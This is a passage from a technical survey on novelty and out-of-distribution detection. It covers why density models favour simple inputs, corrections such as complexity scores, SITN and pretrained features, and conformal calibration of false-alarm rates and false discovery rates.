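The reversal also occurs outside images. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a flow on two-second recordings of brain activity, each with 19 channels and 3,800 readings, and then filtered out the fast oscillations in the test recordings. The flow tended to assign higher density to recordings with more of the signal removed. The AUROC was 0.461 when everything above 45 Hz was removed, 0.246 with a cut-off of 30 Hz, and 0.016 with a cut-off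 of 15 Hz.

### Simple images and compression

Filtered recordings and house numbers are both simple, and Serrà and colleagues proposed simplicity as the explanation in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019). In their test, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they started from an image of random noise, averaged neighbouring pixels in several steps, and enlarged each result to the original size. The images grew simpler with each step, and their likelihood rose. The effect also appears within a single collection. Bomatter and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds had the highest densities.

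The remedy is to subtract what simplicity alone would explain. A file compressor such as PNG needs fewer bits for a simple image, and its compressed size, $L(x)$ bits per reading, serves as the measure of complexity. The novelty score for an image with $D$ readings is

$$S(x)=-\frac{\log_2\hat p(x)}{D}-L(x).$$

Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per reading under the flow and 5 under PNG, and a house number takes 2.5 and 3. The photograph is more novel by density alone, because it takes more bits under the flow. Subtracting the PNG bits gives corrected scores of −1.5 for the photograph and −0.5 for the house number. The house number is now more novel, because the flow improves less on PNG there. The corrected score is a likelihood ratio that uses the compressor as the background density.

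The correction therefore works only as well as the compressor represents what different kinds of image have in common. In tests by Bomatter and colleagues, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.782. For a flow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it lowered the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.728 to 0.224. *SCOPED* reports a similar correction for a diffusion model, with an AUROC of 0.921 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.080 when the two datasets are swapped. So the correction can replace a bias toward simple images with a bias toward complicated ones.

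### What flows learn about pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause inside the flows. They found that flows learn how nearby pixels correlate, along with general ways of turning images into noise that aren't specific to the training collection, so the density depends little on what the picture shows. A flow trained on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs can also predict pixels from their surroundings in a picture of a house number, and more accurately, because a painted wall varies so little.

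If so, a flow that can't rely on neighbouring pixels should do better. The researchers redesigned the coupling layers to favour image content over local detail, and detection improved. According to Kim and colleagues, the researchers also found that the reversal was weaker when the flow received features from another network instead of raw pixels.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found the same general knowledge of images in a Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The model often accurately restored noisy pictures of textures such as stripes, although it had never trained on that texture collection. Its loss, used as a novelty score, failed badly on these textures but worked fairly well on a collection of plant and animal species.

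### Would a perfect density have the same problem?

According to Bomatter and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attribute the failures to errors in the estimated density. The true distribution behind CIFAR-10 presumably almost never produces a close-up of a house number, so its density there should be tiny, but training barely penalises a model for overestimating it. Suppose a flow assigns a total probability of one in a million to images that resemble house numbers. Moving all of it to the photographs would remove the reversal but barely improve the training objective, because it would raise the photographs' log density by only about 0.000001, when the log density of such an image is typically in the thousands.

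Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022) offered a different explanation, based on entropy, which Kim and colleagues restate and extend. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the alternative distribution and $\hat P$ the model. The average of $\log\hat p$ over states from $Q$ equals minus the entropy $H(Q)$, minus the divergence $D(Q\|\hat P)$, a number that is zero if the model describes $Q$ perfectly and positive otherwise. The same holds for $P$, and subtracting gives

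$$E_P[\log\hat p]-E_Q[\log\hat p]=D(Q\|\hat P)-D(P\|\hat P)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

For a perfect model, $D(P\|\hat P)$ is zero. States from $Q$ then have the higher log density on average whenever

$$H(P)-H(Q)>D(Q\|P).$$

The stuck temperature sensor, for which the exact density had an AUROC of only 0.06, meets this condition. Its readings vary a tenth as much as normal ones, so the entropy difference is $\ln10\approx2.30$, which is larger than the divergence of 1.81. If ten independent sensors all stick in this way, the AUROC drops to about one in a hundred million, because every sensor adds to the gap.

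Kim and colleagues proved that the gap can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. To test this on images, they split the images into statistically independent components, kept between 30 and 1,024 of them, and trained a RealNVP flow on those. With CIFAR-100, a 100-category relative of CIFAR-10, as the normal data, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.084 with 1,024 components and 0.349 with 30. When SVHN, which has lower entropy, was the normal data, using fewer components reduced the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.862. Both trends fit the theory, though dropping components also discards information about the images.

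Whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would show the reversal depends on $D(Q\|P)$. If photographs of objects and animals never look like house numbers, this divergence is infinite, the condition for the reversal fails, and the error is in the estimated density, as Zhang and colleagues hold. If the two distributions overlap enough for the divergence to be smaller than the entropy difference, even a perfect model would show the reversal. Samples alone can't determine which case is true, because they leave the density undetermined in regions where there are no samples. In either case, the equation holds for trained models. They give house numbers a fairly high density, so $D(Q\|\hat P)$ is small and the entropy difference exceeds it.

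The equation also explains why likelihood ratios help. With a background density $b$ and the score $\log\hat p(x)-\log b(x)$, the entropies cancel, and the gap becomes

$$D(Q\|\hat P)-D(P\|\hat P)+D(P\|B)-D(Q\|B).$$

If the background model $B$ describes both kinds of image equally well, only the first two terms remain. Their difference is positive if the flow describes its own training distribution better than the alternative.

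Kamkari and colleagues (2024) describe simplicity geometrically. According to Bomatter and colleagues, their explanation is that novel images can lie where the model's distribution is nearly flat, with room to vary in only a few directions. Density is high there, but the volume is so small that the region has almost no probability. If a region is a tenth as wide as usual in 100 directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of $10^{100}$, so its density can be $10^{90}$ times higher than elsewhere while its probability is $10^{10}$ times lower. Their method estimates an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the distribution extends around it, and applies thresholds to both this number and the density. Kim and colleagues report that this improved detection. The method requires the full matrix of derivatives of the flow, which is feasible to compute for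 Glow but takes too much computation for large modern flows.

These accounts overlap a good deal, since a simple image compresses well, comes from a distribution with low entropy and can vary in few directions. They disagree most about the remedy. If estimation error causes the detection failures, a better model of the pixels should eventually fix them, but if entropy causes them, the score has to change.

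### Tables of ordinary measurements

Kim and colleagues compared detectors on 47 tabular datasets, which are more like the pump's readings than like photographs. Flagging low density under NICE, a simple flow with a constant volume factor, ranked first with an average AUROC of 0.858. The local outlier factor averaged 0.817, the isolation forest 0.801 and the one-class support vector machine 0.656. RealNVP, a more flexible flow, did worse than NICE on every overall measure, as did the typicality test, which was designed to correct the reversal.

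The paper counts a reversal only when most rival methods beat the flow and even the smallest of their winning margins exceeds a set amount, because a low AUROC alone might only mean that the anomalies are hard to detect. With minimum margins between 0.3 and 0.6, no dataset qualified. This criterion is lenient, since a single rival that barely beats the flow is enough to keep a dataset from counting as a reversal. But the flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 only on *yeast*, at 0.465, and no rival beat it by more than 0.17 on any dataset, which supports the same conclusion.

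The difference must come largely from the data, because NICE's constant volume factor can't explain it. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, any Glow with constant volume would still show the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whatever parameters it learned, provided that the noise distribution has a log-concave density, as the normal distribution does. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation, which they measured by dividing an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary, by the number of readings. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 readings and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 11, a ratio of 0.4%. For three of the tabular datasets, the ratios were 42%, 70% and 81%.

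Of the 28 datasets on which the flow didn't finish in the top two, 82% had a ratio below one half. This figure would be more informative alongside the corresponding share for the other 19 datasets. The EEG recordings do support the general point, though, because the reversal also occurred on them, and they have thousands of closely related readings even though they aren't images.

### Better densities and worse detectors

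Even with a good representation, fitting the density more closely can make detection worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows this with ResNet-50, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture to the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its decision. The mixture had one Gaussian per class, all with the same covariance matrix. They then blended this matrix step by step with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. With each step, the mixture fit held-out normal images less well, but its AUROC for detecting images of unfamiliar classes improved.

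A second experiment used RealNVP flows of various sizes, trained on the CelebA portraits and tested on CIFAR-10. The flows with the poorest fit were bad at detecting novel images. Detection improved with the fit up to a point, then declined as the fit improved further.

A plausible cause of the mixture result is that the fitted covariance matrix magnifies differences along directions in which normal features barely vary, whether or not novel images differ there. The paper found that keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers had to look at the novel images to choose those directions, and the best directions for one novel collection made detection of others worse. The identity matrix happened to suit the novel classes in this experiment, but the researchers could not have known that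 from the normal data alone.

Järve and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained a diffusion model on the features of ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, and compared it with simpler estimators on the same features. With CIFAR-10 as the normal collection and similar photographs as the novel ones, the AUROC was 0.60 for a kernel estimate, 0.63 for a Gaussian mixture, 0.69 for a single Gaussian and 0.87 for the diffusion model's density. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet, however, the diffusion model's AUROC was only 0.52, against 0.71 for the single Gaussian, perhaps because the diffusion model was too small for so many classes. Together, the two papers show that a better fit does not reliably lead to either better or worse detection.

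Moving from pixels to features fixed the house-number reversal. The diffusion model's density reached an AUROC of 0.933 on SVHN, compared with 0.945 for the best of six leading methods that used the same features. On the ImageNet subset it was far behind. The approach assumes that features learned to distinguish the known classes also capture whatever makes a state novel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a counterexample with a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Dogs had almost the same features as cats, because training had not required the network to distinguish them. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, and no density over those features could do much better.

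### Slope and curvature

A diffusion model estimates how steeply the log density rises around a state, and *SCOPED* builds a novelty score from this slope without computing the density. It compares the squared length of the slope with the curvature, the rate at which the log density bends downwards, summed over all directions:

$$T(x)=\frac{\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2}{-\nabla^2\log p(x)}.$$

Under mild conditions, the numerator and the denominator have the same average over the training distribution. For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, the slope at $x$ is $-x$ and the curvature is $d$, so $T(x)=\|x\|^2/d$. In the plant with 1,000 sensors, normal states have a $T$ close to 1, and the score and the typicality test classify states the same way.

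On real images the normal value of $T$ need not be 1, so the method fits a kernel estimate to the values for normal images and flags any value that is rare among them. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.091 for the diffusion model's likelihood. Against CIFAR-100 it was 0.477, about the same as guessing. The score also depends on how much noise is added to an image before measuring. A version that used the best noise level for each pair of datasets reached 0.964 and 0.768, but finding that level requires novel images. *SCOPED* therefore relies on novel images upsetting the balance between slope and curvature at a noise level that can be chosen in advance.

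### Testing the noise

Bomatter and colleagues use a flow in yet another way. If the flow is accurate, it turns a normal image into 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One image therefore supplies a whole sample, and standard statistical tests can check it. Their method, called SITN, combines two:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the 3,072 values with the bell curve.
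- A spectral statistic looks for patterns in their order. It divides the standard deviation of the power spectrum by its mean, which gives about 1 for pure noise and more if some frequencies dominate.

Each result becomes a percentile among normal images, and the higher of the two percentiles is the novelty score.

In the plant example, a thousand readings of exactly 1 lie at a typical distance from the origin, but their distribution is far from normal, so the Anderson–Darling statistic detects them. If the readings are instead normal draws sorted from lowest to highest, their values still fit a normal distribution, and only the spectral statistic detects the pattern.

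The table compares the AUROC of SITN with those of the density and the typicality test, all computed with the same flows.

| Normal images | Novel images | Density | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
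| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The weakest result, 0.671, is for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a pair where small details of the set-up strongly affect the score. CelebA's portraits are larger than CIFAR-10's images, so researchers must resize one of the collections. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier method whose AUROC on this pair was 0.502 when its developers shrank the portraits and 0.999 when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images instead. Enlarging the images blurred them, and the higher score reflected little more than that blur.

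Bomatter and Gouk report that SITN had an AUROC of 0.990 on the EEG recordings filtered at 15 Hz, where the density had 0.016. SITN also detected the mild filter at 45 Hz (0.822), but a filter that removed only oscillations below 2 Hz was harder to detect (0.604).

SITN is known to wrongly flag images with large plain areas, even ones from CIFAR-10, because the flow doesn't turn these areas into proper noise and traces of them remain. SITN also depends on how the flow represents images, and better training wouldn't remove this dependence. A standard normal distribution looks the same after any rotation, so rotating a flow's noise variables doesn't change the density of any image. But the rotation could turn a thousand identical values into values that look random. SITN therefore assumes that the flows networks happen to learn keep the peculiarities of novel states visible in individual noise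 variables and in their order.

### Frozen pretrained features

The simplest recent method relies almost entirely on the representation. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) passed the normal images through unmodified networks from DINOv3, a family of general-purpose vision networks. They fitted a single Gaussian to the resulting features without using any labels, and scored new images by their Mahalanobis distance.

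For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was between 0.983 and 0.997, depending on the size of the network. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where *SCOPED* had done no better than guessing when applied to pixels, the largest network reached 0.970. Two harder tests used the 200-class subset of ImageNet as the normal collection and photographs of other classes as the novel images. From the smallest network to the largest, the AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.865 on one test and from 0.700 to 0.908 on the other.

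Barkley and colleagues also adapted the slope-and-curvature score of *SCOPED* to these features. The choice of detector mattered less as the features improved. On the two harder tests, the adapted score's average AUROC was 0.093 below the Gaussian's with the smallest network, and the difference was 0.005 with the largest. The pattern was similar for language models. On a test of detecting requests outside the topics a system handles, the Gaussian scored 0.791 with features from BERT, an older model, and 0.903 with features from Qwen3-4B, while the adapted *SCOPED* detector scored 0.815 and 0.900.

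A single Gaussian is a crude model, and it can succeed here only if the features already place novel states far from normal ones. Whether they do depends on what the network learned beforehand, from a collection much larger than the set of normal images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested some classifiers that had been trained on a larger version of ImageNet that included the supposedly novel classes. Their AUROC for detecting those classes jumped, while their accuracy on the normal ones hardly changed.

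Features can also leave out differences that matter. Designers of image networks often want the output to stay the same when the lighting changes or the picture is slightly noisy. To the extent that they succeed, a density over the features will miss a failing camera, which a density over the pixels might have caught.

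## Setting the threshold from a finite sample

Every detector needs a cut-off for its novelty score. People rarely choose ε directly, because a density has units and its estimated value depends heavily on the estimator. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) observes that practitioners often set thresholds by intuition or by looking at a plot, and then don't know how often they will flag normal states by mistake. Instead, they can choose the false alarm rate α and use a sample of normal states to set the cut-off.

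### Why the fitting data give the wrong threshold

The obvious method is to score the recorded states and set the threshold at the empirical quantile that a share α of the scores exceeds. This gives too many false alarms if the estimator was fitted to the same states, because a flexible estimator raises the density at exactly those points.

A kernel estimate with a bandwidth of 0.5 can give a false alarm rate of zero on the fitting data and still flag nearly every new reading from the running motor. Each of the ten motor temperatures from the earlier example adds a bump 0.08 high at its own position, so a cut-off just below 0.08 flags none of them. A new reading of 13 degrees, halfway between two recorded ones, has an estimated density of only 0.022. A new reading reaches the cut-off only if it falls within about a hundredth of a degree of a recorded one.

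### Calibration on held-out states

The remedy is to set the threshold on normal states that played no part in the fitting:

1. Divide the normal states at random into a fitting set and a calibration set of $n_{\text{cal}}$ states.
2. Fit the estimator to the fitting set and then leave it unchanged.
3. Compute the novelty score $s(x_i)$ of each calibration state.
4. For a new state $x$, compute the conformal p-value

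$$\hat\pi(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n_{\text{cal}}+1},$$

and flag the state if this is at most α.

The symbol # stands for the number of calibration states that satisfy the condition. If two of 99 calibration states are at least as novel as the new state, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, which triggers an alarm at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01.

With 99 calibration states and α = 0.05, the rule flags the states that score above the fifth-highest calibration score. If the score is minus the log of the estimated density and the fifth-highest value is 4.2, the cut-off corresponds to ε = $e^{-4.2}$, or about 0.015. Calibration therefore produces a density threshold, but it applies only to this particular density estimate.

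The p-value also estimates π(x), the probability in the definition that a fresh normal state has a density as low as the one observed. Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*, proved this for a related score, the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. If the density is smooth and $k$ grows suitably with the sample, the share of normal states with a distance at least as large as that of x approaches π(x). Flagging states whose share is below α then recovers the smallest region that has probability 1 − α. For their proof, they also split the sample, measuring the new state's distance within one half and the recorded states' distances within the other, because overlapping neighbourhoods would make the distances depend on each other.

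### Why the false alarm rate is at most α

The guarantee for the conformal p-value requires only that the calibration states and a fresh normal state are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the training distribution are exchangeable, but readings taken a minute apart generally aren't. The guarantee doesn't require smoothness or a large sample.

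Let $k$ be $\alpha(n_{\text{cal}}+1)$, rounded down. The new state and the calibration states together make $n_{\text{cal}}+1$ states. We call one of these states extreme if at most $k$ of them, including itself, score at least as high as it does. The new state has a p-value of at most $\alpha$ exactly when it is extreme.

At most $k$ states can be extreme. To see this, take the extreme state with the lowest score. All the other extreme states score at least as high, and by definition no more than $k$ states do. Exchangeability gives every state the same probability of being extreme, and these $n_{\text{cal}}+1$ equal probabilities add up to the average number of extreme states, which is at most $k$. Therefore

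$$P\big(\hat\pi(X)\le\alpha\big)\le\frac{k}{n_{\text{cal}}+1}\le\alpha.$$

*Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) gives a two-line version of this argument and calls the result well known.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the score. At α = 0.05, even a detector that ranks states backwards, and so flags the most ordinary temperatures, will flag at most 5% of normal states. As with Ohn's rule that uses no data, a correct false alarm rate doesn't show that the detector finds novelties.

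The 1 in the numerator stands for the new state itself. Without it, a state that scores above all 99 calibration states would have a p-value of zero, and the detector would flag it even at α = 0.001. Because one fresh normal state in 100 scores that high, the false alarm rate would be ten times the target.

The scoring rule must also stay fixed after fitting. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors in PyOD, a widely used software library, don't meet this condition, so their p-values have no guarantee. No fundamentally different method provides such a guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a new proof that any prediction set with the required coverage under every exchangeable distribution must be conformal for some choice of score.

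### How many calibration states are enough?

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n_{\text{cal}}+1)$, so α = 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration states. With only 99, a detector at that α never raises an alarm, however abnormal the reading. An α this small is reasonable for the pump, because at one reading a minute it still gives about 1.4 false alarms a day.

Randomization can remove this lower limit. In the standard version, a new state with $A$ calibration scores above its own and $E$ equal to it receives the p-value

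$$\frac{A+(E+1)U}{n_{\text{cal}}+1},$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For a fresh normal state, the result is exactly uniform. But a burning motor that scores above all 99 calibration states gets a random value between 0 and 0.01, so at α = 0.001 it has only a 10% chance of raising an alarm. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, conclude that randomization can produce extra discoveries but doesn't generally replace a larger calibration sample. They also examined a tempting improvement, which gives the smallest random numbers to the most novel states in a batch, and proved that it can make the p-values invalid.

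Cross-validation instead uses every state for both purposes. It fits the detector several times, each time leaving out a different part of the sample, and scores each state with a detector fitted without it. This gives finer p-values from the same data, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the guarantees are not equivalent to the exact guarantee for a single split.

The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets that the technician might have drawn, whereas the monitor may use a single set for years. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the false alarm rate varies from one set to another. For each of the 99 calibration scores, there is some probability that a fresh normal state scores higher. If there are no ties, these probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The detector's false alarm rate at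 α = 0.05 is the fifth-smallest of them, which follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution.

That distribution has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give a false alarm rate above 5%. The middle 90% of sets give rates between 2% and 9%, or 29 to 130 false alarms a day for the pump. With 999 calibration states, the range narrows to between 3.9% and 6.2%. The relative spread is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha n_{\text{cal}}}$, so a smaller α needs a proportionally larger calibration set for the same relative accuracy.

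A technician who wants assurance about the particular calibration set in use can choose a stricter cut-off. If the detector flags only states that score above the second-highest of 99 calibration scores, its false-alarm rate follows a Beta(2, 98) distribution and stays below 5% with 96% confidence. The false-alarm rate then averages 2%, and the detector also catches fewer novel states. Bates and colleagues extend this idea to all thresholds at once by raising every p-value. With 1,000 calibration states and 90% confidence, their correction based on the Simes inequality raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

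### Testing many states at once

As the pump example showed, false alarms can far outnumber true ones when novel states are rare. The false discovery rate is the expected share of normal states among the flagged ones, where the share counts as zero if the detector flags nothing.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this rate. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the first $k$ states. Suppose ten pumps have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and six values above 0.2. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The first four p-values are within their limits and the other six are not, so the procedure flags four pumps.

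The usual proof for this procedure requires p-values that are independent or depend on each other in a particular way. Conformal p-values aren't independent, because they share a calibration set. If that set contains few high scores, every p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence is the kind the proof allows when the scores have no ties, so the false discovery rate stays at or below α on average over calibration sets. On a day without novel readings, a single alarm makes the share of false alarms 100%, so for α = 0.1 the procedure has at most a 10% chance of raising any alarm that day. In an example by Hennhöfer and colleagues, an isolation forest with 1,000 calibration states found 99% of the anomalies in a standard dataset, and 18% of its alarms were false, against a target of 20%.

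Other procedures are less robust. Fisher's test sums the logarithms of a batch's p-values to decide whether the batch contains any novel state. The correlation between two p-values is only about 1% with 99 calibration states, but these correlations add up in the sum. Bates and colleagues calculate that, with large samples and three times as many new states as calibration states, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. This rate approaches 50% as the ratio of new states to calibration states grows.

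Testing many states also requires a much larger calibration set. To flag a single novel reading among a day's 1,440 at α = 0.1, the procedure needs a p-value of at most 0.1/1,440, which requires at least 14,399 calibration states. With 999, it flags either at least 15 readings or none.

The limit on the false discovery rate again applies to an average, so the share of false alarms on a particular day may exceed it. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share that hold for many cut-offs at once.

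### Different situations and changing conditions

A monitor with an overall false alarm rate of 5% can have very different rates in different situations. Suppose the motor temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree at night and 5 degrees by day, and the monitor knows both densities exactly. If half the readings come from each period, a single density threshold with an overall rate of 5% flags 1.3% of the night readings and 8.7% of the day readings. Ohn notes this effect and recommends a different score, the estimated probability that another reading under the same conditions would have a higher density. With exact densities, that score gives a rate of 5% both by night and by day. With estimated densities it may not, and no method can guarantee the exact rate in every situation without assumptions about the distribution.

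If there are only a few distinct situations, the technician can calibrate each one separately, provided that each has enough calibration states. When conditions vary continuously, as the time of day does, the technician needs localized p-values. A number of bicycle rentals that is ordinary at 8 in the morning may be novel at 3 in the morning. For each state, *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* estimates the share of states with lower scores under similar conditions, giving more weight to states recorded at a similar hour. It then uses these shares in place of the scores in the ordinary p-value formula. The estimate treats the calibration states and the new state alike, so they remain exchangeable and the earlier proof still applies.

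An earlier localized p-value used only calibration states, and there may be few of these at any given hour. The newer method also compares against the other unchecked states, weighted by an estimated density ratio because some of them may be novel. In tests with a target false discovery rate of 20%, the newer method found 57% of the novelties in bicycle rental data, compared with 39% for the earlier localized method and 26% for ordinary conformal p-values. On house prices, the figures were 79%, 62% and 57%, respectively.

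However, both tests suit a local comparison. The researchers created the rental novelties by raising counts by the overall average plus half the 80th percentile for that hour, so a raised count at 3 a.m. may still be ordinary for the day. They defined the unusual houses as the most extreme 10% within each of two price groups. The finite-sample guarantee for a localized p-value is also an average over all conditions, so it doesn't ensure a 5% false alarm rate at 3 a.m.

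If the distribution of normal readings changes after calibration, even the average guarantee fails. Suppose the technician calibrates the monitor in January, and summer weather then warms a healthy motor by 2 degrees. The cut-off flagged the 5% of winter readings that were more than 1.96 degrees from the usual value, but it now flags 52% of readings.

Weighted conformal p-values can correct for some changes. They weight each calibration state by the ratio of how common its conditions are now to how common they were during calibration. If hot days are now three times as common, readings from hot days count three times as much. Hennhöfer and colleagues list the requirements: what is normal under given conditions must stay the same, the ratio must be accurate, and the new conditions must have occurred during calibration, so data from a January without hot days can't be reweighted to represent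 July. Weighting also disturbs the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, though perhaps not by much. *Almost Controlled* (2026) describes a case with 32 tests in which the false discovery rate was about 11.1% for a target of 10%.

The p-values can also reveal a change. If each new state is compared with all earlier ones, the p-values are independent as long as the states remain exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this independence to build a running test. One version starts with a statistic of 1 and multiplies it by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ after each p-value $p$. For uniform p-values this factor averages 1, and the probability that the statistic ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Three successive p-values of 0.01 multiply the statistic by 125, which is strong evidence of a change, though not necessarily of a fault.

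### Extreme value theory for the far tail

Counting calibration scores gives no information beyond the highest of them. A reading slightly above that score and one from a burning motor get the same p-value. Extreme value theory extrapolates by fitting a curve to the highest scores. For most common distributions, the amount by which a score exceeds a high level $u$ approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

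$$P(S>u+y\mid S>u)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale σ describes how far the scores typically extend beyond $u$, and the shape ξ describes how slowly the tail decays. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 calibration scores exceed 8, by 1.2 on average, and the best fit has ξ = 0. The probability of a score above $8+y$ is then $0.01\,e^{-y/1.2}$, which falls to one in a million at a score of about 19. Counting alone could not give a p-value below about one in 10,000. But the one-in-a-million estimate depends heavily on ξ, which has a standard error of about 0.1 when estimated from 100 scores. If ξ is really 0.2 and the average excess is still 1.2, the probability of a score above 19 is about 25 in a million. Lowering $u$ provides more scores for the fit, but the Pareto formula describes them less accurately.

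*Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) applies this method to the negative log of an estimated density. Density estimates are least reliable in the sparse regions where novel states lie, but fitting the tail of the scores separately works despite considerable error in the density estimate. However, the fitted tail lacks the finite-sample guarantee of the conformal p-value.

A study of hospital patients shows why the threshold shouldn't be calculated from the fitted density alone. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013), in *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, started with a mixture of 400 Gaussians for four vital signs, based on about 3,500 hours of data from 150 stable patients. They applied it to patients at another hospital, including about 16,000 hours without any abnormal event. Low densities among these normal readings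 had a clearly different distribution from low densities among readings simulated from the mixture. A threshold calculated from the mixture alone would therefore have had the wrong false alarm rate.

The researchers then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution directly to the low densities of the real normal readings. It matched most of them but deviated at the most extreme values. The match is encouraging because the readings were clearly not independent. They had produced 20 record low densities by the point where independent readings would have produced only about 12. The low densities of deteriorating patients followed a different distribution, so the fitted tail might help to distinguish these patients from stable patients with unusual readings. The study didn't measure how many false alarms this would avoid.

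### Abnormal states in the normal sample

Now suppose that three of the 99 calibration states came from an unnoticed fault and score higher than the 96 normal ones. At α = 0.05 the cut-off is still the fifth-highest score, which is now the second-highest normal score. The false alarm rate drops to 2/97, or about 2.1%, and the detector misses more novelties. At α = 0.03 the cut-off is the lowest of the three fault scores, so the detector flags only states that score above it.

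Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound. With $n_0$ normal and $n_1$ abnormal calibration states, the false alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F),$$

where $F$ is the expected share of the abnormal states that score at or below the cut-off. In the example $F$ is zero and the bound equals the actual rate, 2.1%. Contamination therefore makes the detector more cautious as long as $F$ is below 1 − α, which holds when abnormal states tend to score high.

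Abnormal calibration readings that score low raise the false alarm rate instead. If a temperature sensor stuck near its usual value for 49 of the 99 calibration readings, the fifth-highest score is the fifth-highest of only 50 normal ones, and the false alarm rate rises to 5/51, or 9.8%. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) adds that the protection can fail if abnormal states enter the data used to fit the score. A detector fitted to examples of a fault may give that fault a low score, and readings of the fault in the calibration set then lower the cut-off.

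Removing the highest-scoring calibration states is a poor remedy, since some of them are normal. Bashari and colleagues compared several ways of cleaning the data on six image collections. CIFAR-10 photographs were the normal states, the fitting and calibration data each had 5% contamination, and α was 0.01. The table gives averages over the six collections.

| Calibration data | False alarm rate | Detections relative to no cleaning |
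|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Top 5% of scores removed | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Confirmed anomalies among the 50 highest scores removed | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All anomalies removed | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Normal states among 50 chosen at random | 0% | 0 |

Removing the top 5% without inspection produced the most detections, but only because its false alarm rate was more than three times the permitted rate. Inspecting the 50 highest scores and removing only the confirmed anomalies recovered most of the detections lost to contamination. Using the 50 inspections to build a clean calibration set instead achieved nothing, because 50 states can't give a p-value below 1/51, or about 0.02.

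## States met by an agent over time

An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, partly determines its own states, because each action affects what comes next. The pump's readings, by contrast, don't depend on what the technician does with them. Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training keeps changing that rule.

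### The distribution that a policy visits

If the policy and the environment stay the same, the share of time an agent spends in each state usually approaches a fixed value. These long-run shares form the stationary distribution, which takes the place of the training distribution $p$ and depends on both the policy and the environment.

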